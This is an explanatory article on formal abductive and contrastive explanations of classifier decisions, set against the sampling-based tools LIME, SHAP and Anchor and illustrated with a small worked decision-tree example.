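# Formal abductive and contrastive explanations of classifier decisions, compared with LIME, SHAP and Anchor

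## What is being explained, and by what kinds of explanation?

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into classes. A bank might use one to label loan applications "good loan" or "bad loan", and a hospital might use one to diagnose patients from their symptoms. Engineers usually train classifiers on past cases, and the resulting model is often a large collection of decision trees or a neural network, where nobody can simply look up the reason for a particular decision. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to find these reasons.

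A formal explanation is a set of input features with a property proven for every input the classifier could receive. In an abductive explanation, the values of a few features guarantee the decision. An explanation is contrastive if changing only the features in the set could change the decision. Neither kind includes unnecessary features. The more widely used tools, LIME, SHAP and Anchor, run the classifier on a sample of inputs and estimate from the outputs which features mattered. They work on almost any model, but their results are not proven for inputs outside the sample.

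### Features, classes and the feature space

A feature is one item of the input, such as an applicant's income or marital status, and its domain is the set of values it can take. A domain may contain two values, a list of categories, or all the real numbers. The feature space is the set of all combinations of feature values that the classifier accepts. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) writes the classifier as a function κ (kappa) that maps each point of the feature space to one class. An instance is a pair (v, c), where v is an input and c = κ(v) is the class κ assigns to it.

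This function has a value for every combination of feature values, including those no applicant will ever have, such as being 19 years old with thirty years in the same job. Much of the disagreement over formal explanations is about whether such combinations should count.

The thing to explain is the function κ, not the part of the world it makes predictions about. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, stress that a classifier is a definite function from features to decisions, however it is implemented. If the function is silly, a correct explanation of it will look silly too, which can be very useful. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. Their explanation of one decision pointed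 to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the fault lay in the classifier rather than the explanation.

Joao Marques-Silva, a computer scientist at ICREA and the University of Lleida in Spain, has co-written much of the formal literature. A conference talk by Marques-Silva (2026), *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, contains an example small enough to check by hand, and it will serve throughout. The classifier has four features, x1 to x4, each with the domain {0, 1}, and two classes, 0 and 1. If x1 = 0, the class is 1 exactly when x2 = 1 or x4 = 1. If x1 = 1, the class is simply the value of x3. As a decision tree, read from the top:

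```
x1
├── 0 → x2
│       ├── 0 → x4
│       │       ├── 0 → class 0
│       │       └── 1 → class 1   ← the instance
│       └── 1 → class 1
└── 1 → x3
        ├── 0 → class 0
        └── 1 → class 1
```

The four binary features give a feature space of 16 points, of which ten are in class 1 and six in class 0. The instance is the input (x1, x2, x3, x4) = (0, 0, 1, 1) together with its class, 1. Its path through the tree tests x1, x2 and x4, but not x3. Even in a tree this small, the path includes a condition that the explanation doesn't need, x2 = 0. If x2 were 1 and the other features stayed the same, the class would still be 1.

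### A set of features, or a score for each

Explanations of a single decision come in two formats, which *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls feature selection and feature attribution. Feature selection in effect answers "Why?" by returning a set of features whose values in that instance are enough for the prediction. Feature attribution gives every feature a number for its relative importance.

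LIME and SHAP are attribution methods. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example of LIME, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" with weights in favour of the prediction and "no fatigue" with a weight against it. SHAP's scores have the additional property that they sum to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) makes part of their definition.

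Anchor returns a rule, which is a set of conditions on features. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) applied it to a model that predicts whether loans from the Lending Club website will go bad, and one rule was that a FICO credit score of 649 or less means a bad loan. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, includes Anchor only as a boundary case because a rule doesn't give each feature a score. Abductive and contrastive explanations are also sets, so they belong with Anchor among the methods that select features rather than score them.

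The format of an explanation affects how it can be compared with others. Anchors and abductive explanations are both rules of roughly the form "if these conditions hold, expect this class", so a researcher can test either by searching for counterexamples. A list of scores contains no such rule. To test it against a formal explanation, a researcher must first turn it into a set of features, for instance by keeping those with the highest scores, and must decide how many to keep, since the tool doesn't. Unlike a bare set, though, scores rank the features and distinguish those that pushed towards the class from those that pushed away from it.

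### Checked on a sample, or proved for every input

Heuristic explainers such as LIME, SHAP and Anchor estimate an explanation by running the classifier on sampled inputs, while formal explainers derive one from a logical or mathematical description of the model.

A classifier with 30 binary features has 2^30 possible inputs, a little over a billion. If someone conjectures that a property holds for all of them and tests 10,000 at random without finding an exception, the test has covered about one input in 100,000. If there are a thousand exceptions, a sample of this size will miss all of them about 99% of the time. The test does support the weaker conclusion, at the usual 95% confidence level, that exceptions make up less than about 0.03% of the inputs, but that still allows for some 320,000 exceptions.

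Trying all billion inputs would take eighteen minutes at a million runs a second. With 60 binary features, it would take about 36,000 years at the same speed. With real-valued features, there are infinitely many inputs, so trying them all is impossible.

Whether the weaker conclusion is good enough depends on the use. Someone who wants to know how a model usually behaves may accept 0.03%, but someone certifying that a safety rule has no exceptions will not. Ribeiro and colleagues are open about offering the weaker conclusion with Anchor. They put "sufficient" in quotation marks and require an anchor's precision, the share of inputs matching the rule that get the same class, to reach a set threshold, 95% in their experiments. Even this guarantee holds only with high probability and under a chosen way of generating inputs. LIME is meant to give a description that is faithful in the neighbourhood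 of the instance. An abductive explanation also starts from one instance, but its guarantee covers the whole feature space. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, proposes the word "localized" for this combination, to distinguish it from "local".

LIME and KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, also draw their samples at random, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that rerunning either one on the same input changes the scores. In its LIME experiments, rerunning the method altered the feature ranking more than did the data change that the study set out to measure.

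A heuristic explainer works by sampling, so it only needs to be able to run the model. It can therefore explain a classifier whose owner keeps the internals secret, whereas the usual formal explainer needs the internals in a form that a solver can process.

### How a solver covers inputs it never lists

A solver can prove a claim about a billion inputs without checking each one. "Every input with these feature values gets class 1" is true exactly when no input with these values gets another class. So it is enough to search for one counterexample, provided the search can establish that there is none. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes the two possible outcomes. The solver either finds values for the free features that change the class, or finds that the formula is unsatisfiable, which means that no counterexample exists.

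The running example shows this in miniature. Does x1 = 0 together with x4 = 1 force class 1? Three short conditions, which logicians call clauses, describe class 0 completely:

- x1 = 1 or x2 = 0
- x1 = 1 or x4 = 0
- x1 = 0 or x3 = 0

Adding x1 = 0 and x4 = 1 produces a contradiction, because when x1 is 0 the second clause can hold only if x4 = 0. So no counterexample exists. This reasoning does not depend on x2 or x3, so it covers all four inputs with x1 = 0 and x4 = 1. If the classifier had 26 more features that the tree ignores, the same reasoning would cover 2^28 inputs, about 268 million.

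SAT solvers do this on a large scale. They take a formula over true-or-false variables and look for values that make the whole formula true. The step just taken is called unit propagation. When it can set no more variables, the solver guesses a value. On reaching a contradiction, it works out which guesses caused it and adds a new clause that rules out that combination. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* that these learned clauses are why a modern solver need not exhaust the search space to refute a formula. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers extend the method to statements about numbers and other objects. In the common design that Barrett and Tinelli describe in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a SAT solver handles the logical structure and passes the arithmetic to specialised solvers. Mixed-integer solvers work on linear inequalities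 in which some variables must be whole numbers. They split the space into parts and, for each part, drop the whole-number requirement, which leaves a much easier problem. If that problem has no solution, the solver can discard the part. This suits neural networks built from rectified linear units, because each unit outputs either its input or zero, and a single yes-or-no variable can record which.

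These solvers are not guaranteed to be fast. SAT was the first problem shown to be NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every formula, and Fichte and colleagues caution that a solver may not answer within a reasonable time. In practice, solvers often perform better than this worst case suggests. Around the turn of the century, SAT solvers could already handle formulas with tens of thousands of variables from hardware and software verification. Mixed-integer solvers became roughly a thousand times faster between 2001 and 2020, according to *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (2026). Researchers treat the solver as an oracle and call each yes-or-no question they put to it an oracle call. The number and difficulty of these calls largely determine how much computation a formal explanation requires.

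### From LIME to abductive explanations

Research on explaining AI systems goes back to the 1970s and 1980s, as Marques-Silva recounts in *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), but the present methods are much newer. LIME appeared in 2016, followed in 2017 by SHAP, whose scores are based on the Shapley value, a rule from 1950s game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The three people who made LIME introduced Anchor in 2018. They had noticed that a reader of a LIME explanation cannot tell how far from the instance it still applies. In their example, LIME gives "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", and a reader might expect the same effect in sentences where "not" doesn't have it.

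The first formal explanations of this kind appeared in mid-2018. Shih and colleagues took classifiers based on Bayesian networks, which compute probabilities, and converted each one into a decision diagram, a compact relative of the decision tree that always gives the same decisions as the original. From the diagram they computed prime-implicant explanations, which are sets of features that, once fixed, guarantee the decision however the other features change. The conversion took the most computation. Even for naive Bayes classifiers, the simplest family, their upper bound on the diagram's size grows exponentially with half the number of features.

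In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, released in November 2018 and presented at the AAAI conference in early 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva skipped the conversion. They encoded the model as a set of constraints and queried an SMT or mixed-integer solver directly, so the method applied in principle to any classifier that could be encoded. They tested it on neural networks. The name comes from abduction, which in logic means reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. Marques-Silva notes that the two definitions are equivalent despite the different methods. "Abductive explanation" has since become the more common term, and "sufficient reason" is a third name for the same thing. Contrastive explanations followed in 2020.

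Relations between the two schools have not been friendly. In slides for the 2026 talk, Marques-Silva calls rigorous explainability with LIME, SHAP or Anchor "a myth". The slides also give a combined citation count of over 120,000 for the three papers behind those tools and a fourth paper, from 2019.

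## How do LIME, SHAP and Anchor build an explanation?

All three tools run the classifier on altered copies of the instance and summarize the outputs. LIME fits a linear formula to the outputs, SHAP splits the output among the features, and Anchor looks for a rule under which the class rarely changes. SHAP also has a faster version that works directly on the structure of decision trees.

### LIME: a linear formula fitted near the instance

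LIME first breaks the instance into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) in an image. The classifier may use less readable inputs, such as word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), but the explanation concerns only whether each part is present.

The procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues give for LIME has four steps:

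1. Make a large number of copies of the instance, each with a random selection of its parts switched off. Switching off a word removes it, and switching off a superpixel turns it grey.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the instance. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
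4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded probabilities from the parts present. The fit makes the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible while using at most K parts.

The coefficients of the formula are the explanation. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, then refits the formula using only those parts.

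The running example has only 16 inputs, so LIME can use them all instead of a sample. Here, a feature counts as present when it agrees with the instance, (0, 0, 1, 1), and every input has the same weight. A feature's coefficient is then the average class when it agrees with the instance minus the average when it doesn't. Seven of the eight inputs with x3 = 1 are in class 1, as are three of the eight with x3 = 0, so the coefficient of x3 is 7/8 − 3/8 = 1/2. The coefficients of x1, x2 and x4 are 1/4, −1/4 and 1/4.

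x3 therefore gets the largest coefficient, even though the instance's path through the tree never tests it. This is because x3 decides the class whenever x1 = 1, and with equal weights those eight inputs count as much as the eight that share the instance's value of x1. The kernel is meant to correct this. If each feature that differs from the instance halves an input's weight, the coefficients of x1 to x4 become 1/9, −2/9, 1/3 and 4/9, so x4 now has the largest. If each difference cuts the weight to a quarter, they become 0.04, −0.16, 0.20 and 0.64. As the kernel narrows further, the coefficient of x4 approaches 1 and the others approach 0, since x4 is the only feature that can change the class on its own.

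The ranking therefore depends on the kernel width, which has no obviously correct value. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes the width as hard to tune, particularly with many features, and adds that LIME's usual sampling method ignores dependencies between features.

Ribeiro and colleagues promise that the formula is faithful near the instance but don't say how faithful, and a linear formula can't always match the model closely there. In the flat-weight fit above, the formula accounts for only 7/15 of the variance in the class. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled copies and showing the result to the user. They also admit that some behaviour can't be explained with a given choice of parts. For example, no list of superpixels can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because every superpixel is sepia.

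HF-LIME, the method in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), uses a nonlinear formula, which can fit more closely than LIME's linear one. Its error was lower than LIME's on every dataset and classifier tested, but a nonlinear formula no longer has one coefficient per feature.

### SHAP: the output shared out among the features

SHAP scores each feature of an instance by how much learning its value changes a guess at the classifier's output. The guess starts at the average output, when no feature values are known, and changes as the values are learned one at a time, until all are known and it equals the actual output. The size of each change depends on which values were learned earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order.

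Write E(S) for the average output over inputs that match the instance on the features in S. With n features, the score of feature i is:

```
φ(i) = sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of

       |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!
       -------------------  ×  [ E(S with i added) − E(S) ]
               n!
```

The fraction is the share of orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. For x4 in the running example, with all 16 inputs equally likely, the sum has eight terms:

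| Features already known | E without x4 | E with x4 | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| x1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| x2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| x3 | 7/8 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| x1, x2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| x1, x3 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| x2, x3 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Multiplying each change by its weight and adding the results gives x4 a score of 7/24. The same calculation gives 1/24 for x1, −1/12 for x2 and 1/8 for x3. The four scores sum to 3/8, which is the instance's class, 1, minus the average class, 5/8.

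SHAP ranks x4 first, whereas LIME with flat weights ranks x3 first, although both use the same 16 inputs. Each flat LIME coefficient is exactly twice the change in E from learning that feature when no other is known. SHAP also counts the changes from learning a feature after others, and learning x3 never changes the guess once x1 = 0 is known.

Lundberg and Lee justify dividing the output this way with a uniqueness theorem. They consider every method that explains an output as a sum of one number per feature, and require three properties. Local accuracy means the numbers add up to the output. Missingness means an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means a feature's score does not go down when a change to the model makes the feature contribute at least as much as before, whatever other features are present. Only the Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's usual settings do not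 produce these values. In the example where each difference halves the weight, LIME's formula gives 26/27 at the instance, but the classifier gives 1, so local accuracy fails.

The theorem determines how to divide the output once E is fixed, but not which E to use. The scores above assume that every input is equally likely. If x1 = 0 in 95% of inputs and the other features stay uniform, the scores of x1 to x4 become 0.004, −0.121, 0.0125 and 0.367. The score of x3 falls to a tenth of its former value, even though the classifier and the instance are the same.

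Lundberg and Lee define E(S) as a conditional expectation, an average over inputs as they would occur given the known values. Estimating it requires knowing how the features depend on one another, so KernelSHAP by default assumes that they are independent. It takes a background dataset, often of 100 rows, keeps the instance's known values and fills in the unknown ones from each row in turn. This could produce unrealistic inputs, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, treat the background as part of what SHAP computes, since a different background defines a different E and therefore different correct scores.

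An exact calculation also needs E(S) for every one of the 2^n sets of features. KernelSHAP gets round this with a regression like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear fit yields exactly the Shapley values if a set of s features out of n has the weight

```
(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]
```

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, sets of one, two and three features have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Nearly empty sets count as much as nearly full ones, whereas LIME favours copies close to the instance. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so KernelSHAP forces the formula to be exact for those two.

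With many features, KernelSHAP fits the formula to a random sample of sets, so the scores become estimates. Nobody had proved a bound on the error for a given number of samples when Musco and Witter (2024) began the work in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. Their variant, Leverage SHAP, picks a set size at random and then a random set of that size. With on the order of n log n evaluations of E, its fit is provably close to the best possible with high probability. In their experiments, its error was about half that of the KernelSHAP in the standard SHAP library. They note that Chen and colleagues have since proved a bound for KernelSHAP too. Both bounds take E as given, so they cover the error from sampling sets but not the effect of the choice of background.

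SHAP does not need sampling for decision trees and collections of trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which computes E(S) from the tree itself. At a node that tests a known feature, TreeSHAP follows the instance's branch. At any other node, it averages the results of both branches, weighted by the share of training examples that went each way. In the running example, suppose that only x3 is known and that training examples split evenly at every node. The left half of the tree then averages 3/4 and the right half gives 1, so E is 7/8, as in the table.

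Repeating this for every set would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP instead sends all the sets down the tree together and tracks what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each leaf. Its running time then grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) added a version that uses background rows and assumes independent features, as KernelSHAP does. The two versions define E differently, so their scores can differ when features are correlated, but each is exact for its own definition.

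### Anchor: a rule that almost always holds

A list of coefficients or scores does not specify which other inputs it applies to. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a region around the instance together with a simple classifier intended to imitate the original classifier in that region. LIME roughly fits this definition, since it uses a linear classifier, but the extent of its region is uncertain. SHAP does not fit, because neither the region nor the simple classifier is clear. An anchor fits exactly, because its region contains the inputs that meet the rule's conditions and its simple classifier gives all of them the same class.

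An anchor's precision is the share of inputs matching its rule that get the same class as the instance, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that match the rule. Both depend on a chosen distribution of inputs, D. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues generate a matching input by fixing the features in the rule and copying the other features from one row of a validation dataset, so that those features appear in combinations that really occurred. For text, they replace the words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech.

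Anchor's guarantee has the form

```
P( precision ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ
```

where τ is the 95% threshold and δ was 0.05 in the original experiments. The threshold tolerates exceptions to the rule, up to one matching input in twenty. The other allowance, δ, is for bad luck in sampling, which could make a rule look more precise than it is. More sampling can reduce δ, but it does nothing about the exceptions that τ permits. Among the rules that qualify, Anchor prefers the one with the greatest coverage. In a first version of the method, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, had looked for the shortest rule instead.

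The search starts from an empty rule, which every input matches, and tries adding each of the instance's feature values as a condition. Anchor compares the resulting candidates by estimating their precision with as few runs of the classifier as possible. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler trying to find the best of several slot machines in few plays. Anchor keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on each candidate's precision. It repeatedly samples inputs for two candidates, the one with the highest average precision so far and the one with the highest upper bound among the rest. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound exceeds the first's lower bound by no more than a tolerance, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.1. If the first candidate's precision is still below τ, the search adds another condition.

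If x1 = 0 in 95% of inputs in the running example and the other features are uniform, the empty rule has a precision of 0.7375. The candidates x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1 and x4 = 1 have precisions of 0.75, 0.5, 0.7625 and 0.975, respectively. The rule "x4 = 1" therefore passes τ = 0.95, and it covers half of all inputs. However, the inputs (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1) match the rule and get class 0. They are two of the eight matching points in the feature space, but under D they make up only 2.5% of the matching inputs.

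If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the same rule has a precision of only 0.75 and fails. The best single condition is now x3 = 1, with a precision of 0.875, and adding x4 = 1 raises it to 1. The rule "x1 = 0 and x4 = 1" has the same precision and coverage, but a search that kept only x3 = 1 after the first step would never find it. Anchor reduces this risk with a beam search, which keeps several candidates at each step (ten in the original experiments) instead of one.

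Anchors become long close to a decision boundary. An income model gave one man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, including his age band, race, marital status and occupation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more informative in such cases. They also acknowledge that two anchors for different classes can match the same input, though they consider this unlikely.

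Their main argument for rules is that people apply them more accurately. In one study, 26 students saw explanations of a model's decisions and then predicted its output on new inputs or answered "I don't know". On the income data, after one explanation, all the predictions made with an anchor were correct, compared with 68% of those made with a LIME explanation. Participants with anchors were also more cautious, making a prediction in 43% of cases, compared with 89% for those with LIME. After a second explanation on the same data, predictions made with LIME were slightly more accurate, at 90% against 87%. Participants took less time with anchors on every task, and 21 of the 26 preferred them.

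### Speed and repeatability

The time this sampling takes is roughly the number of model runs times the time per run. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a decision of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies. It took about ten minutes for a large image network. KernelSHAP needs more runs because it evaluates each set of features on every background row. With 1,024 sets and 100 rows, that can mean 102,400 inputs per explanation. At this setting, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics card to explain 9,000 credit decisions, or roughly ten seconds each. TreeSHAP is far faster where it applies. Lundberg and colleagues used it to explain a decision of a model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

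Anchor's running time varies the most of the three methods. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured average times of 0.18 seconds for boosted trees on income data, 8.5 seconds for a random forest on the same data, and 513 seconds for Llama 3 8B, a language model, judging the sentiment of film reviews. They cut these times by storing unfinished rules and adapting them to similar inputs. The speedup ranged from 1.7 times for a random forest to 8.7 times for Llama, where the rules grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions on average. They set δ to 0.6, which by their definition guarantees only a 40% probability that a rule meets the precision threshold. A lower δ would need more samples.

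Solver-based tools can be faster than Anchor. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that fits a decision tree to imitate the classifier, then derives rules from the tree by constraint solving. The tool ran ten to a hundred times faster than Anchor, but its rules were longer on average, and it sometimes returned no rule, whereas Anchor always returned one.

Random sampling also means that two runs can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant copies little weight. Later results are mixed. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) repeated each LIME explanation ten times and found very consistent coefficients for detecting faults in energy systems. The coefficients varied more when a neural network predicted energy use, especially near the boundaries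 between building types. On tree-based models, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) gave LIME lower stability scores than SHAP in every comparison. GLIME, a variant of LIME, aims to reduce this variation by drawing its copies close to the instance. According to *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026), such methods make LIME more stable but do not eliminate the variation.

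Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP computes its scores without random sampling, but KernelSHAP's scores can vary between runs. Hwang and colleagues reran KernelSHAP five times on the same model and inputs, drawing a new background of 100 rows each time. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the leading feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. That dataset's ten features form only 1,024 sets, which all fit within the sampling budget, so the background rows are the likely cause. On two smaller datasets, the leading feature kept first place in about 96–97% of runs.

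The instability is easy to miss because small changes in the scores are enough to reorder features whose scores are close. The runs looked almost identical when compared by the distance between their lists of scores. High confidence in the prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation. Summarising the background by a few typical rows, a common shortcut, made the runs agree much better. But on the large credit dataset, the resulting scores were three to eight times as far from those computed with the full training data as the scores from random backgrounds were.

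## When are features sufficient or contrastive over the whole feature space?

An abductive explanation (AXp) answers "Why this class?", and a contrastive explanation (CXp) answers "Why not another class?" Both are defined only in terms of the classifier κ and the instance, so whether a set of features qualifies doesn't depend on a sample or on how likely each input is.

### Two definitions

Let (v, c) be the instance. A set X of features is sufficient, or a weak abductive explanation, if

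```
for every x in the feature space:
    (x_i = v_i for each feature i in X)  →  κ(x) = c
```

In words, the classifier gives the instance's class to every input that has the instance's value on each feature in X. An AXp is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed.

A set Y of features is a weak contrastive explanation if

```
there is an x in the feature space:
    (x_i = v_i for each feature i outside Y)  and  κ(x) ≠ c
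```

A set of features Y is a weak contrastive explanation if at least one input has the instance's value on every feature outside Y and gets a different class. Such an input is called a witness. A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a weak contrastive explanation that no longer meets this condition if any feature is removed from it.

An abductive explanation (AXp) lists features to hold fixed, and a contrastive explanation (CXp) lists features to let vary. Ignatiev and colleagues describe AXps as *selectis paribus* (selected things being equal) and CXps as *ceteris paribus* (all other things being equal).

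In the running example, the instance is (0, 0, 1, 1) with class 1. Fixing x1 = 0 and x4 = 1 forces class 1, as we saw from the three clauses for class 0. Fixing x3 = 1 and x4 = 1 also forces it, because x4 = 1 gives class 1 when x1 = 0, and x3 = 1 gives class 1 when x1 = 1. No single feature is sufficient, so {1,4} and {3,4} are both AXps. The other four sufficient sets, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} and the full set, each contain at least one of these two.

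Changing x4 to 0 produces the input (0, 0, 1, 0), which has class 0, so {4} is a CXp. Changing x1 and x3 together produces (1, 0, 0, 1), which also has class 0, but changing either one alone leaves the class at 1, so {1,3} is the only other CXp.

The AXp {3,4} contains feature 3, which the instance's path through the tree never tests. Someone who read the explanation off the path and dropped the unneeded condition x2 = 0 would find {1,4} but miss {3,4}.

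### Adding features does no harm

Adding a feature to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because every input that matches the larger set of fixed values also matches the original ones and so has class c. Adding a feature to a weak contrastive explanation also leaves it a weak contrastive explanation. The new feature becomes free but can keep its old value, so the input that showed a change of class before is still allowed.

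Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so to check that a set is minimal, it is enough to try removing each feature on its own. If removing several features at once left a sufficient set, putting back all but one of them would keep it sufficient, so removing that one feature alone would also leave a sufficient set.

Probabilistic rules, by contrast, can lose precision when conditions are added. Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a probabilistic extension of their prime-implicant explanation (another name for an AXp). If all 16 inputs in the running example are equally likely, the rule "x3 = 1" has a precision of 7/8. Adding the condition x1 = 0 lowers the precision to 3/4, and adding x2 = 0 as well lowers it to 1/2, although both conditions are true of the instance. The original rule therefore passes a threshold of 0.85 but fails it once x1 = 0 is added. Marques-Silva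 lists this as one of the difficulties of probabilistic abductive explanations.

"Minimal" here means subset-minimal, which is weaker than smallest. Shih and colleagues give the example of a naive Bayes classifier that decides university admissions from four yes-or-no features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and having a good grade average. An applicant with all four gets in, and the decision has three AXps:

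- experience and grades
- experience, first application and exam
- first application, exam and grades

Neither of the longer sets has a feature to spare, even though a set of two features would do.

### Why each kind determines the other

Anyone who knows all the CXps of a decision can work out all its AXps without consulting the classifier again, and vice versa. This is because the AXps are the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, and vice versa. A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them.

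1. A set Y can change the class exactly when its complement, the set of all features outside Y, is not sufficient. The complement is sufficient if every input that matches the instance outside Y has class c. The denial of this is that some such input has another class, which is the definition of a weak contrastive explanation.
2. A sufficient set X and a set Y that can change the class always share a feature. If they shared none, Y's witness would match the instance on all of X and so have class c, but a witness has another class.
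3. If X shares a feature with every CXp, then X is sufficient. Otherwise, by step 1, the features outside X could change the class. They would contain a CXp, and X would share no feature with it.
4. By steps 2 and 3, the sufficient sets are exactly the hitting sets of the CXps. The minimal sufficient sets, which are the AXps, are therefore the minimal hitting sets.

The other direction has the same proof with the roles exchanged. If Y shared a feature with every AXp but changing the features in Y could not change the class, the features outside Y would be sufficient. They would then contain an AXp that shares no feature with Y, which contradicts the assumption.

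In the running example, a set that hits both {4} and {1,3} must contain 4 and either 1 or 3, which gives {1,4} and {3,4}. A set that hits both of these must contain either 4 or both 1 and 3, which gives back {4} and {1,3}. Six of the 16 sets of features are sufficient, so by Step 1 the complements of the other ten can change the class.

In the admissions example, the minimal hitting sets of the three AXps are the five CXps, which are all the pairs of features except first application and exam. This is consistent with the classifier's probabilities. An applicant who lacks only first application and exam has a 91% probability of admission, well above the 50% threshold, while lacking any other pair brings the probability below 30%. Experience and grades form both an AXp and a CXp. Together they guarantee admission, and an applicant who lacks both but has the other two features is rejected.

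*From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) derives the duality from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, which relates the possible faults in a system to the sets of assumptions that conflict with its observed behaviour. Here, the instance's feature values contradict the statement "the class is not c". An AXp is a minimal set of values that keeps the contradiction, and a CXp is a minimal set of values whose removal resolves it. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) proves the same duality in a more general setting.

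The duality can also reveal mistakes in answers worked out by hand. The 2020 paper uses a textbook example, a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. The user skips long items, reads short ones that start a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. For a short item by a known author in a new thread, Ignatiev and colleagues give length and thread as the only AXp, a mistake that doesn't affect the theorem. If this were the only AXp, thread alone would be a CXp, but the user also reads a short follow-up by a known author. The missing AXp is length and author, which is easy to overlook because the item's path through the tree ends before the test on the author.

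### Relevant and necessary features

A feature is relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one AXp. Marques-Silva notes in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) that this is equivalent to appearing in at least one CXp. To see why, suppose feature i belongs to an AXp X. Without i, X is not sufficient, so changing i and the features outside X can change the class. These features therefore contain a CXp. Every CXp shares a feature with X, so this one must contain i. A similar argument proves the converse.

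In the running example, features 1, 3 and 4 are relevant for the instance (0, 0, 1, 1), and feature 2 is not. The classifier does use x2 for other instances. For example, changing x2 alone changes the class of (0, 0, 0, 0), which is 0.

The word "necessary" has more than one meaning in this literature. Marques-Silva calls a feature AXp-necessary if every AXp contains it. Such a feature is always a CXp by itself. If every AXp contains i, the other features include no AXp and are therefore not sufficient, so changing i alone can change the class. The converse also holds, because every CXp shares a feature with every AXp, so the only member of a one-feature CXp must be in every AXp. Feature 4 is necessary in this sense. In the admissions example no feature is, although all four are relevant. A CXp-necessary feature belongs to every CXp, and fixing it alone guarantees the class. The running example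 has no such feature.

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at UCLA, and his co-authors apply "necessary" to a whole condition rather than to a feature. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, starts from what he calls the complete reason for a decision. This is the weakest condition that guarantees the class and uses only the instance's own feature values, joined by "and" and "or". In the running example it is

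```
x4 = 1  and  (x1 = 0 or x3 = 1)
```

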